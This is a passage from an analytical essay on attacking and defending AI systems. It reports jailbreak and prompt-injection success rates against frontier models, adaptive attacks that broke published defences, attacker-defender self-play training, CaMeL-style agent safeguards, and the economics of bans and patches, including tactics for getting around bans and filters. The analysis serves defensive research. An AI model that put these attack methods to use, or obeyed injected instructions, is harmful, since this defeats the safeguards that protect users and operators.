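In Go, the attacker was far weaker than its victim in ordinary play and still won nearly every game. Anyone judging by the gap in playing strength would have expected it to have no chance.

But the Go adversary had trained at length against one frozen victim, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had 25 attempts at each request and no training against the target. An attacker with so little opportunity to learn about its target has to rely on the general ability it already has, but one with enough time and access can use search instead. The gradient attack in the compute experiments is an extreme case, since it breaks models that can answer MMLU-Pro questions even though it can't answer any itself.

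Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with access to a model's parameters are usually stronger than conversational ones, and that their framework could fail if someone trained a weak model into a specialised attacker. They also point out that language models trained to attack one target have often done poorly against newer ones. Similarly, the Go adversary rarely beat programs other than its target. General ability may therefore be most useful to an attacker facing many different targets, or one that keeps changing.

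Knowledge of people may be particularly useful to an attacker. The attackers' success rates correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering. This doesn't prove that understanding people makes a model a better attacker, because able models tend to do well in every subject. But it fits the attackers' methods, which depend on persuasion, and the researchers recommend that developers measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

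General ability can also improve the search for attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed attack algorithms that succeeded on up to 80 percent of harmful requests, compared with at most 50 percent for earlier methods. A capable model can therefore help an attacker without talking to the target, and someone with much less skill can run the finished algorithm.

### Small attackers against current models

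*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used two of the same methods, TAP and PAP, against three of Anthropic's 2026 models. The attackers were open Qwen models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, with their safety training removed. They worked through 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, judged the answer harmful.

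| Target | TAP | PAP | Attempts that got any answer | TAP, answered attempts only | PAP, answered attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 91% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 56% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 76% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

These rates are low, as expected when small attackers face frontier models, but they don't fall steadily from one release to the next. Across both methods, the attackers succeeded 5.8 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7 percent against Fable 5 and 8.2 percent against the newest model, Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most robust however many judges had to agree. The order of the other two is less certain, because Opus 4.8 was the least robust when only one or two judges had to agree.

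Part of Fable 5's advantage came from attempts it didn't answer. When only answered attempts are counted, TAP did almost as well against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. But PAP, a single persuasive rewording with no feedback from the target, still worked about 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5 when both answered.

Franco used a newer attacker for Fable 5.1 than for the other two models, and did not retest Fable 5 with it. A better attacker could explain some of the increase, but it should have helped with both methods, and TAP's rate on answered attempts rose only from 9.7 to 12.1 percent. Fable 5.1 also became harder to break on child-safety requests under TAP, which a stronger attacker can't explain. The models had different weaknesses. Across the two methods, attackers succeeded on 9.2 percent of cybersecurity attempts against Opus 4.8, and on about 1 percent or less against each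 Fable model. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 46 percent of attempts succeeded.

Additional rounds of TAP brought little benefit, and about half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first round. Static disguises, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a ready-made template, worked at most 0.2 percent of the time in almost 47,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Longer conversations can be more effective. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo raised its jailbreak success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 4.3 to 78.5 percent by using several turns.

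New training can make one model much more robust than another. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new robustness training techniques, but Astra is also a newer and more capable model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of ability. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, that it checked the improvement with its latest automated attackers.

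### Attackers trained for the job

The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests with a much more specialised attacker. Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan system that produces prompt injections by combining search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against the latest models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training for longer on a wider variety of attacks.

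The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The numbers in brackets are how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt. The safeguards in the last column are detectors that look for hidden instructions in what the model reads.

| Target | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
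| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from 2.7 to 90.9 percent when it faced the better-trained attacker. The original results alone might have made it look fairly safe. Even the original attacker, which had not trained on the latest models, succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5, so specialised attackers can remain useful after a company releases a new model in the same family.

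The most capable targets were not the most robust. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Opus 5, but the stronger attacker succeeded on 19.5 percent of attempts against it, less than a quarter of the rate against Opus 5. When the targets answered without reasoning first, the attacker's success rate roughly doubled against Sonnet 5, to 40.3 percent, but fell slightly against Opus 5, to 84.9 percent.

The Fable 5.1 figures are harder to interpret because they partly measure another model. When Anthropic's filters flag a request as a possible cyberattack, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack came from those answers. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack, but the filters had already removed the most suspicious-looking requests, so the remaining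 attacks may have been weaker.

The safeguards cut the success rate per attempt considerably, to about a fifth of its previous level for Opus 5. But the attacker still got through at least once in every scenario. Whether this counts as protection depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices.

Models also look much safer when the attacks are fixed in advance. Gray Swan tested them with 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, across coding, tool use and operating a computer. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8 percent chance against Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. The scenarios differ from those in the Shade tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Opus 5 did worse against the stronger attacker than its low rate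 here would suggest.

Automated attackers do better in some settings than in others. When Shade attacked models operating a computer through its screen, it succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, even without the detectors. Anthropic reports the stronger attacker's results only for coding, where the tests show how much a better attacker can change the results.

Anthropic considers the coding test very generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they plan to attack, and repeated failures may give them away. Both points are reasonable, but an attacker can practise on a similar task built with the same publicly available model. The intended victim might then see none of the failed attempts, only the final attack.

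## Defences for language models against attackers that adapt

Developers often test a new defence on published attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks developed against each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the new tests, most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, and none withstood the attacks.

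Two of the 12 defences try to stop prompt injection by changing only the prompt. One puts markers around parts of the text to show the model what to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Old attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Participants in an online competition of over 500 people also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

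Tests with old attacks can mislead in two ways. A developer who knows which attacks will be used may unintentionally build a defence that blocks little else. The attacks may also no longer work on the model, even without a defence. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, the standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence would have looked excellent on that model.

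Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of compute to find out whether each of 12 defences could be broken at all. The attackers broke all 12, but the results don't show how much effort a successful attack requires. The researchers argue that if a cluster of GPUs can break a defence in a day, the defence shouldn't count as secure in the way that good cryptography is.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

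In the nine-round Go experiment, the two sides took turns training, each against a frozen opponent. Two newer methods for language models train both sides at once, so the attacker keeps changing while the defender learns.

The first, Self-RedTeam, comes from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). One model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a plain request, which is harmful half the time. In half the rounds, the defender gets this request unchanged. In the rest, the model first plays the attacker and rewrites the request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. It then answers as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.

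A separate judging model classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gains points for giving harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and loses points for the opposite. The attacker's score on these points is always the reverse of the defender's. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a bonus for preserving the original intent of the request, since otherwise it could swap a difficult request for an easier one.

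Liu and colleagues prove that if such a game reached a Nash equilibrium, the defender would answer every possible prompt safely. If the defender answered even one prompt unsafely, the attacker could always win by sending that prompt every time. The defender would then do better by switching to refusing everything, which is safe, so the two players would not be in equilibrium.

The proof has limits that matter in practice. "Safe" means that the judging model scores an answer as safe, and nothing in the proof shows that training will reach an equilibrium. KataGo's self-play had similar theory behind it but ended up far from equilibrium. The proof also relies on a defender that is free to refuse everything, while the real training penalises it for refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues argue that the proof still applies if this penalty is treated as a constraint on the defender. But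 the defender then needs a different fallback strategy that handles every harmful prompt safely and still answers every harmless one. The argument has to assume that such a defender is possible, although producing one is the goal of the training.

The second method, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender. In each round, the attacker writes two versions of a request, and a judging model discards any that change its meaning. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version, and the judge picks the more helpful one if the request is harmless, or the one that better steers the user towards safe, related information if it is harmful.

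The judge then compares the attacker's two versions by the opposite standard. The version that drew the more compliant answer wins if the request was harmful, and the one that drew the more evasive answer wins if it was harmless. Training makes each model more likely to produce its winning texts. Paulus and colleagues chose this standard over reversing the defender's reward because a reversed reward would let an attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps users nor steers them elsewhere well.

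They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench requests. PAIR and TAP are the conversational attacks that Panfilov and colleagues also used.

| Attack | Original model | After Self-RedTeam | After AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Gradient attack | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten attempts | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

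AdvGame reduced PAIR's success rate by more than four-fifths. It did no better than Self-RedTeam against the gradient attack, which produces unreadable strings, because AdvGame trains only on attacks in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues, who developed Self-RedTeam, report a larger benefit from it than this comparison showed, with PAIR's success rate falling from 30.5 to 18.5 percent on the same model. The two tests must have differed, because the original model's results differ too.

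AdvGame reduced usefulness more in some models than in others. Qwen answered all of a set of harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks before AdvGame, and 94.4 percent of them afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to produce good examples of harmless requests that look dangerous, so the defender got too little practice with them.

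It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from letting the attacker learn. When Paulus and colleagues kept the attacker from improving at jailbreaking, the success rate of one set of ready-made jailbreaks still fell from 69.6 to 16.6 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the full method. When they stopped using a running average of each model's parameters to generate the training texts, the rate fell only to 49.5 percent.

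Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed collection of prompts and found a bigger difference. On the same kind of jailbreak, the figure for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 74.2 percent to 51.4 percent with the fixed collection and to 27.2 percent with self-play. The two results are compatible if the defender mainly needs a steady supply of new attacks, which even an attacker that isn't improving can provide. A learning attacker also seems to keep its attacks varied only when the defender is learning too. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it ended up using a single tactic for 86 percent of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 percent under self-play.

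The Go defences failed when researchers froze the finished defender and trained a new attacker against it. Neither paper's main results include this test. PAIR and TAP revise their prompts after each reply, but they carry nothing over from one request to the next. AdvGame's attacker did learn from training, but the defender trained alongside it throughout. KataGo also learned to beat each adversary it trained against, but it then lost to new adversaries.

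The 7.2 percent figure measures how well PAIR does against this defender, and a better attacker could do much better. There is reason to expect this, because Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including three that train a model on examples of attacks. A proper test should be feasible, because the AdvGame run took at most two days on 16 GPUs and its code is public.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

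Another approach is to accept that attacks will sometimes fool the model, and to restrict what the system can do when that happens. The best-known example is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for AI agents that face prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. If a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting, the privileged model receives only that request and writes a short program to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. The quarantined model reads the channel's messages, which an attacker may have written, but it has no tools and can only return an address. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks those records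 against human-written rules before every tool call.

If an attacker has posted "forward this channel to me", the post may change the quarantined model's output, but the model can't add a step to the program. At worst, it can return the wrong address, and a rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the program from using it. But the rule would also block the legitimate message, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. To let that message through, someone has to relax the rule or ask the user to confirm the address.

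*AutoDojo* tested CaMeL and nine other defences on five models. The benchmark's attacker rewrites its malicious text over six rounds and learns only whether each version worked. The table shows results for some of the defences on GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | How it works | Old attack succeeds | Rewritten attack succeeds | Tasks completed |
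|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that look like injections | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with a plan made in advance | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive tool inputs came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
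| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and checks where all data came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard stopped every old attack but more than a quarter of the rewritten ones got through. In one case the attacker's text had become an ordinary-looking entry on a bill, with the attacker's account as the payee. It contained no sentence that read like an instruction, so PIGuard had nothing to delete. (The rewritten attacks sometimes do worse than the old one because the benchmark doesn't let its attacker reuse an existing text, as a real attacker could.)

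Across all five models, the rewritten attacks succeeded against CaMeL at most 1.8 percent of the time, and only on travel tasks. *AutoDojo* attributes this to CaMeL's rules, which depend on where data came from, so rewording an attack makes no difference as long as the rules are correct. The attacker has to find a mistake in the rules or something harmful that they allow. More search doesn't help with this the way it does against a filter, and people can read and correct a rule much more easily than they can a neural network.

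Some of CaMeL's protection may come from the agent doing less. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed only 26 percent of ordinary tasks, and an agent that gets stuck early is hard to hijack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but in the newer tests its completion rate was 25 to 51 percentage points lower than that of the same model without a defence. CaMeL had the largest loss of any defence on four of the five models. It also needs its own rules for each area of work, and earlier researchers found that it completed no tasks on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

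ROPE suggests that the loss of usefulness can be smaller. It checks only sensitive inputs, such as the recipient of a payment, and reduced usefulness by 7 points on GPT-4o-mini. But four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

The value of these designs also depends on how vulnerable the model is without them. CaMeL reduced the share of rewritten attacks that succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1.8 to 0.5 percent, but it also reduced the share of tasks the model completed from 70 to 40 percent, a trade few users would accept. The trade looks better against an attacker stronger than this one, which had six rounds of rewriting. One specially trained attacker beat Claude Opus 5 in 91 percent of attempts.

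The wording of a user's request can also affect how often attacks succeed. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, rewritten attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time when the user had specified everything, 31 percent when the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 54 percent (in only 24 test cases) when the user had left the choice of action open, as in "do everything on my to-do list". For DRIFT, ROPE and a similar defence called Progent, the rate stayed at or below 11 percent in every group. But for many of the open requests, DRIFT and Progent allowed the agent only to read information, which kept it safe partly by preventing it from doing the task. A plan made in advance can restrict an agent only as far as the user's request determines what the agent should do, and people often use agents so that they don't have to specify this.

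Nikolaou and colleagues try to recover some of the lost usefulness. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a long task can fail at the last step because nobody obtained an approval at the start. Their extension translates the whole plan into a finite set of states before anything runs, then uses software to check every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the software returns that path so that the privileged model can repair the plan. The extension can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. To keep the number of states finite, the check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

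None of this protects against jailbreaks. CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

### What a certificate of robustness proves

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given input, no change smaller than a certain size can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the main techniques and argue that people expect too much of them.

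Randomised smoothing is the easiest technique to apply to large models. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. If one label wins by a wide margin among the noisy copies, a small deliberate change can't overturn the result. The guaranteed distance is

*r* = (σ / 2) · (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>2</sub>))

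where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*<sub>1</sub> is a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share and *p*<sub>2</sub> a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Because the shares come from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90 and 10 percent. Φ<sup>−1</sup> gives 1.28 and −1.28, so *r* is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over the image would alter each number by less than 0.002, which nobody would see. But a small sticker that changed 100 pixels by 0.1 in each colour would have a distance of about 1.7, which the certificate doesn't cover. The car in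 the earlier example could therefore still miss the stop sign.

The guarantee usually doesn't cover a slight rotation of the image either. Attacks on text are even less likely to be small changes. PAIR can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning, so a guarantee that holds for a few altered words wouldn't cover the result.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certificate guarantees only that nearby changes to an input won't change the classifier's answer, not that the answer is correct. A useless classifier that gives every input the same label would be certified on all of them. More seriously, an image that an attacker has already altered can be certified with the wrong label, so an operator can't use the certificate to tell whether an attack has taken place. The certificate can even help an attacker by showing which nearby changes won't work. Cullen and colleagues recommend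 showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

CaMeL's rules are more useful for security because they concern what the defender wants to prevent. For example, a bank wants to keep money from going to the wrong account, and a rule can forbid such transfers however the attacker words the message.

### Watching, banning and patching

The tests so far mostly put no limit on failed attacks. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for attacks, close accounts and repair weaknesses while the model is in use.

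Even imperfect detection can help a great deal. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 1 percent chance of working. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 percent. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting the attacker banned. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.01, leads to a ban with probability 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. The attacker succeeds if success comes before the ban, which has probability

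0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9 percent

The model is no harder to fool than before, but the attacker gets only about nine attempts on average. The next table shows results for different chances of a ban.

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

This works only if a ban ends the attacker's access. With ten accounts, the attacker's chance of success rises from 9 to 62 percent, almost what it was without any bans. An attacker would need about 11 accounts per success on average, which would cost about $55 at $5 per account. If the company checks identities and a convincing new identity costs $500, each success would cost about $5,500. The price of an account can therefore matter as much as the quality of the detector.

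An attacker can also get around the ban by practising on a copy of the model, or on a similar open one, where no one is watching, and then using only the best attack on the real system. If that attack has a 30 percent chance of working there, the attacker succeeds before a ban 81 percent of the time. Attacks developed on one model often fail on others, though, so practising this way is most dangerous when the attacker has access to the same model that the target uses.

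Bans also do little against prompt injection, because the account running the agent belongs to the victim. The attacker plants text on a web page or in an email and waits for agents to read it. If 100 agents read it and each has an independent 1 percent chance of obeying, the attacker again has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The defender has to find and remove the text instead.

Detectors also flag some honest users by mistake. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000. It will flag about ten honest requests for each attack it catches. If it catches only a tenth of attacks, that number rises to about 100. A company that banned people after a single flag would mostly ban innocent customers, so it has to wait for several flags or have someone review them, which gives attackers more attempts.

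Patching limits how long an attack remains useful. If an attack costs $3,000 to find, each use costs the attacker $100 if the company fixes the weakness after 30 uses, but only $1 if the fix comes after 3,000. Quick repairs can therefore make attacking unprofitable even if another weakness always exists, as long as the company notices successful attacks and the next weakness is about as expensive to find. The second condition may not hold, since the patch that stopped KataGo from passing too early created a new weakness.

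A recent experiment with simulated robots shows the same problem on a faster timescale. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks on the robots, while another agent wrote a single program to defend against every attack. After each of eight rounds, both sides could study the programs they had just faced and revise their own.

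In the second round of the driving task, all five attacks stopped the car from reaching its goal. The defending agent then wrote a recovery program that could take over the controls, and in the third round the car reached its goal every time. But the recovery program was designed to stand down if another program was sending commands. In the fourth round, an attacker sent commands to make it stand down, and the car crashed. Over all eight rounds, the car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6.

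The defender did worse with a walking robot. In trials against attacks that could stop an undefended robot, the defended one reached its goal only 11 times out of 90. These are single runs in simulation, and the attackers started with access to the robot's internal messages, which they would not have on a well-secured robot. The defender also had to counter five attackers with one program.

Benaharon and colleagues recommend testing every revision against earlier attacks, so that a new repair doesn't undo an old one. That would catch a patch that reopens an old weakness, but not one that creates a new weakness, as the recovery program did. To find new weaknesses before an attacker does, the developer has to attack each patch before releasing it, and the original weakness stays open in the meantime.

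## How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

A developer who keeps attacking and patching a system might eventually run out of weaknesses to fix. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines whether more spending on both sides brings that point closer or just helps attackers. It models ground invasions and the search for software flaws. In both cases, growing investment favours the attacker while budgets are small and the defender once they are large enough, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

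### Measuring the balance at different levels of spending

The basic tool is a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. Success can be a probability or an amount, such as territory captured. Investment can be money or a capability, such as the number of flaws a team can find in a year. If AI doubles everyone's search speed, the effect in the model is the same as doubling both investments.

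One way to use the function is to fix the ratio between the two budgets and see how the attacker does as both grow. Another is to fix the result the attacker wants and calculate

*R*(*D*) = *D* ÷ (the least *A* that achieves this result against *D*)

A higher *R* means an easier attack. *R* is the reverse of the ratio used for the bank, shop and travel assistants, which divided attack cost by defence cost.

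Garfinkel and Dafoe criticise an older definition by the security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, in which the balance is 3:1 if it takes $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defence. This implies that it takes $6 million to overcome $2 million, which rules out any effect of scale. Howe and colleagues found such an effect in experiments on language models. For a model of fixed size, the attack-defence slope was below 1, which means that *R* rises with *D*, so they saw only the part of the pattern that favours attackers.

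### Covering the gaps

The invasion model shows why the advantage can change sides. In it, a border has ten crossing points, and the defending army spreads out evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come. At most one unit of force fits at each point. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through, and loses two units for every defending unit there. Its best plan is to attack as many points as it can at full strength.

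| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies have size 2, the attacker loses 0.4 at each of two points and gets the other 0.6 through. When both have size 5, every point has enough defenders to stop a full-strength attack.

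This depends on the defender being able to cover every point eventually. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is different. Suppose an attacker launches 100 missiles and the defender launches 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. About 20 missiles get through. If each side launches 1,000, about 200 do. The defender could stop this growth only by filling the air around the target with interceptors, which would get in one another's way.

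A filter on a public language model can let more jailbreaks through as attempts increase, even if the company's spending on the filter grows with the traffic. If the filter stops 99 percent of attempts, 10 get through out of 1,000 and 100 out of 10,000. Bans and patches can keep successful jailbreaks from rising in proportion to attempts because they affect later attempts.

### A worked model with ten flaws

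For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe count zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has *N* flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw, the attacker can expect to hold

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*

zero-days. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal efforts, this gives 0.9 zero-days at an effort of 1, 2.5 at an effort of 5, and none at an effort of 10, when the defender has found everything.

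In practice the last few flaws are usually harder to find than the first few. A variant of the model allows for this by letting each side find each flaw independently with probability 1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup> at effort *x*. The attacker wins by holding at least one flaw that the defender missed. For any one flaw, the chance of this is (1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup>) × e<sup>−*x*</sup>, so with ten flaws the attacker's chance of winning is

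1 − [1 − (1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup>) × e<sup>−*x*</sup>]<sup>10</sup>

| Effort by each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Average number of zero-days | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 1.7 | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.5 | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.07 | 6% |

At an effort of 0.1, each side finds about one flaw, and it is rarely the same one. Defensive searching does little good because it removes only about a tenth of what the attacker finds. The security researcher Eric Rescorla similarly argued that, in real software, attackers are unlikely to find the flaws that defenders find. The model's results are consistent with his argument at low effort. At high effort, both sides find nearly everything, and a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero-day.

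In the model, the defender ends up winning 94 percent of the time, even though the attacker needs only one flaw and the defender has to find them all. People often give this asymmetry as the reason attackers will always be ahead.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that a system has a finite number of flaws. The attacker's chances peak when each side has found half of them. Reaching that point takes an effort of 0.69 per flaw, so a system with 100 times as many flaws requires 100 times as much total effort. New code also adds flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if their tools find most of the flaws in a system faster than developers introduce new ones.

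The model also assumes that every fix works and arrives before the attacker can use the flaw. If each fix instead has a one in ten chance of failing or coming too late, the attacker's chance of winning at an effort of 5 rises from 6 percent to 67 percent. More searching by both sides barely lowers it, because even if both find all ten flaws, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is still open.

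A defender can do well without matching the attacker's effort, as long as its own effort is large enough. If the attacker always puts in twice as much effort as the defender, the attacker's chance of winning is only about 6.5 percent once the defender's effort reaches 5. Unlimited effort wouldn't raise that chance, because the attacker can't find more than all ten flaws. But an attacker with an effort of 5 is almost certain to beat a defender with an effort of 0.5.

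The two searches are also independent in the model. If both sides use the same AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If equal efforts found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would never hold a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe regard the short-term effect of automated searching as ambiguous, because more searching by both sides may help attackers at first, while greater overlap helps defenders.

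The last assumption is that an attacker needs only one flaw. But Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. At an effort of 0.69, an attacker that needs at least four of the ten flaws has a 22 percent chance of winning, compared with 94 percent if one is enough. At an effort of 3, the chance falls from 38 percent to less than 0.1 percent. A defender can therefore gain a lot by building a system in layers, so that no single flaw lets an attacker in.

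### Go programs, language models and ordinary software

The three kinds of system differ on most of these points.

| | Go programs | Language models | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of flaws | Very large, because ring fights vary in so many ways | Very large, because attackers can reword a request endlessly | Finite in any one version, but new code adds more |
| What a fix achieves | Stops a known attack, but often not its variants | Often weakens similar attacks without stopping them | Usually closes that particular flaw |
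| When the fix takes effect | When the operator installs a new network | Quickly on the company's servers, perhaps never on downloaded copies | When each user installs the update |
| Budgets | Researchers' attacks used far less compute than the victims' whole training | Companies keep their defence spending private | Large companies spend heavily, but volunteers maintain much of the shared code |
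| Attacker's access | Can run the network as often as needed | Queries only for closed models, parameters for open ones | Can often study a copy in private |
| What counts as a win | Winning most games | One harmful answer, or one harmful action by an agent | Control of a valuable system, which may take several flaws |

Software comes closest to meeting the model's assumptions because programmers can usually find and correct the faulty lines. The correction may introduce a new flaw, but the old one doesn't normally return in a slightly different form. Go-playing programs and language models learn from examples, and what they learn from an attack often protects them only against similar inputs.

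Fixes that generalise poorly have almost the same effect as an unlimited supply of flaws. Suppose each of the ten flaws has 100 variants. If each fix covers only one variant, the defender effectively faces 1,000 flaws, rather than the ten it would face if each fix covered every variant of a flaw.

If each side puts in a total effort of 50, the attacker beats the first defender, who has ten flaws, 6 percent of the time. That effort comes to 5 per flaw, but only 0.05 per variant against the second defender, who has 1,000 variants. Each side then finds about 49 variants, with little overlap, so the attacker is almost certain to win. The attacker's chance falls below one half when each side's total effort reaches about 26 with ten flaws, or about 7,300 with 1,000 variants.

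KataGo's developers were in much the same position as the second defender, because new ring attacks kept getting past their fixes. To an amateur who understands the trick, all those attacks exploit a single flaw.

The supply of ring attacks may be limited, though. Attacks generally took more compute to find in the later rounds of the nine-round experiment, perhaps because the easiest variants were running out. The model can't represent this because it treats every flaw as equally hard to find. If the remaining flaws are much harder to find than the ones already fixed, the defender may be safe in practice long before finding every flaw.

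For language models, the balance depends on how developers defend them. Rules like CaMeL's don't depend on an attack's wording, so all its rewordings count as one flaw, which developers can correct much as they would a flaw in ordinary software.

### Software flaws in 2026

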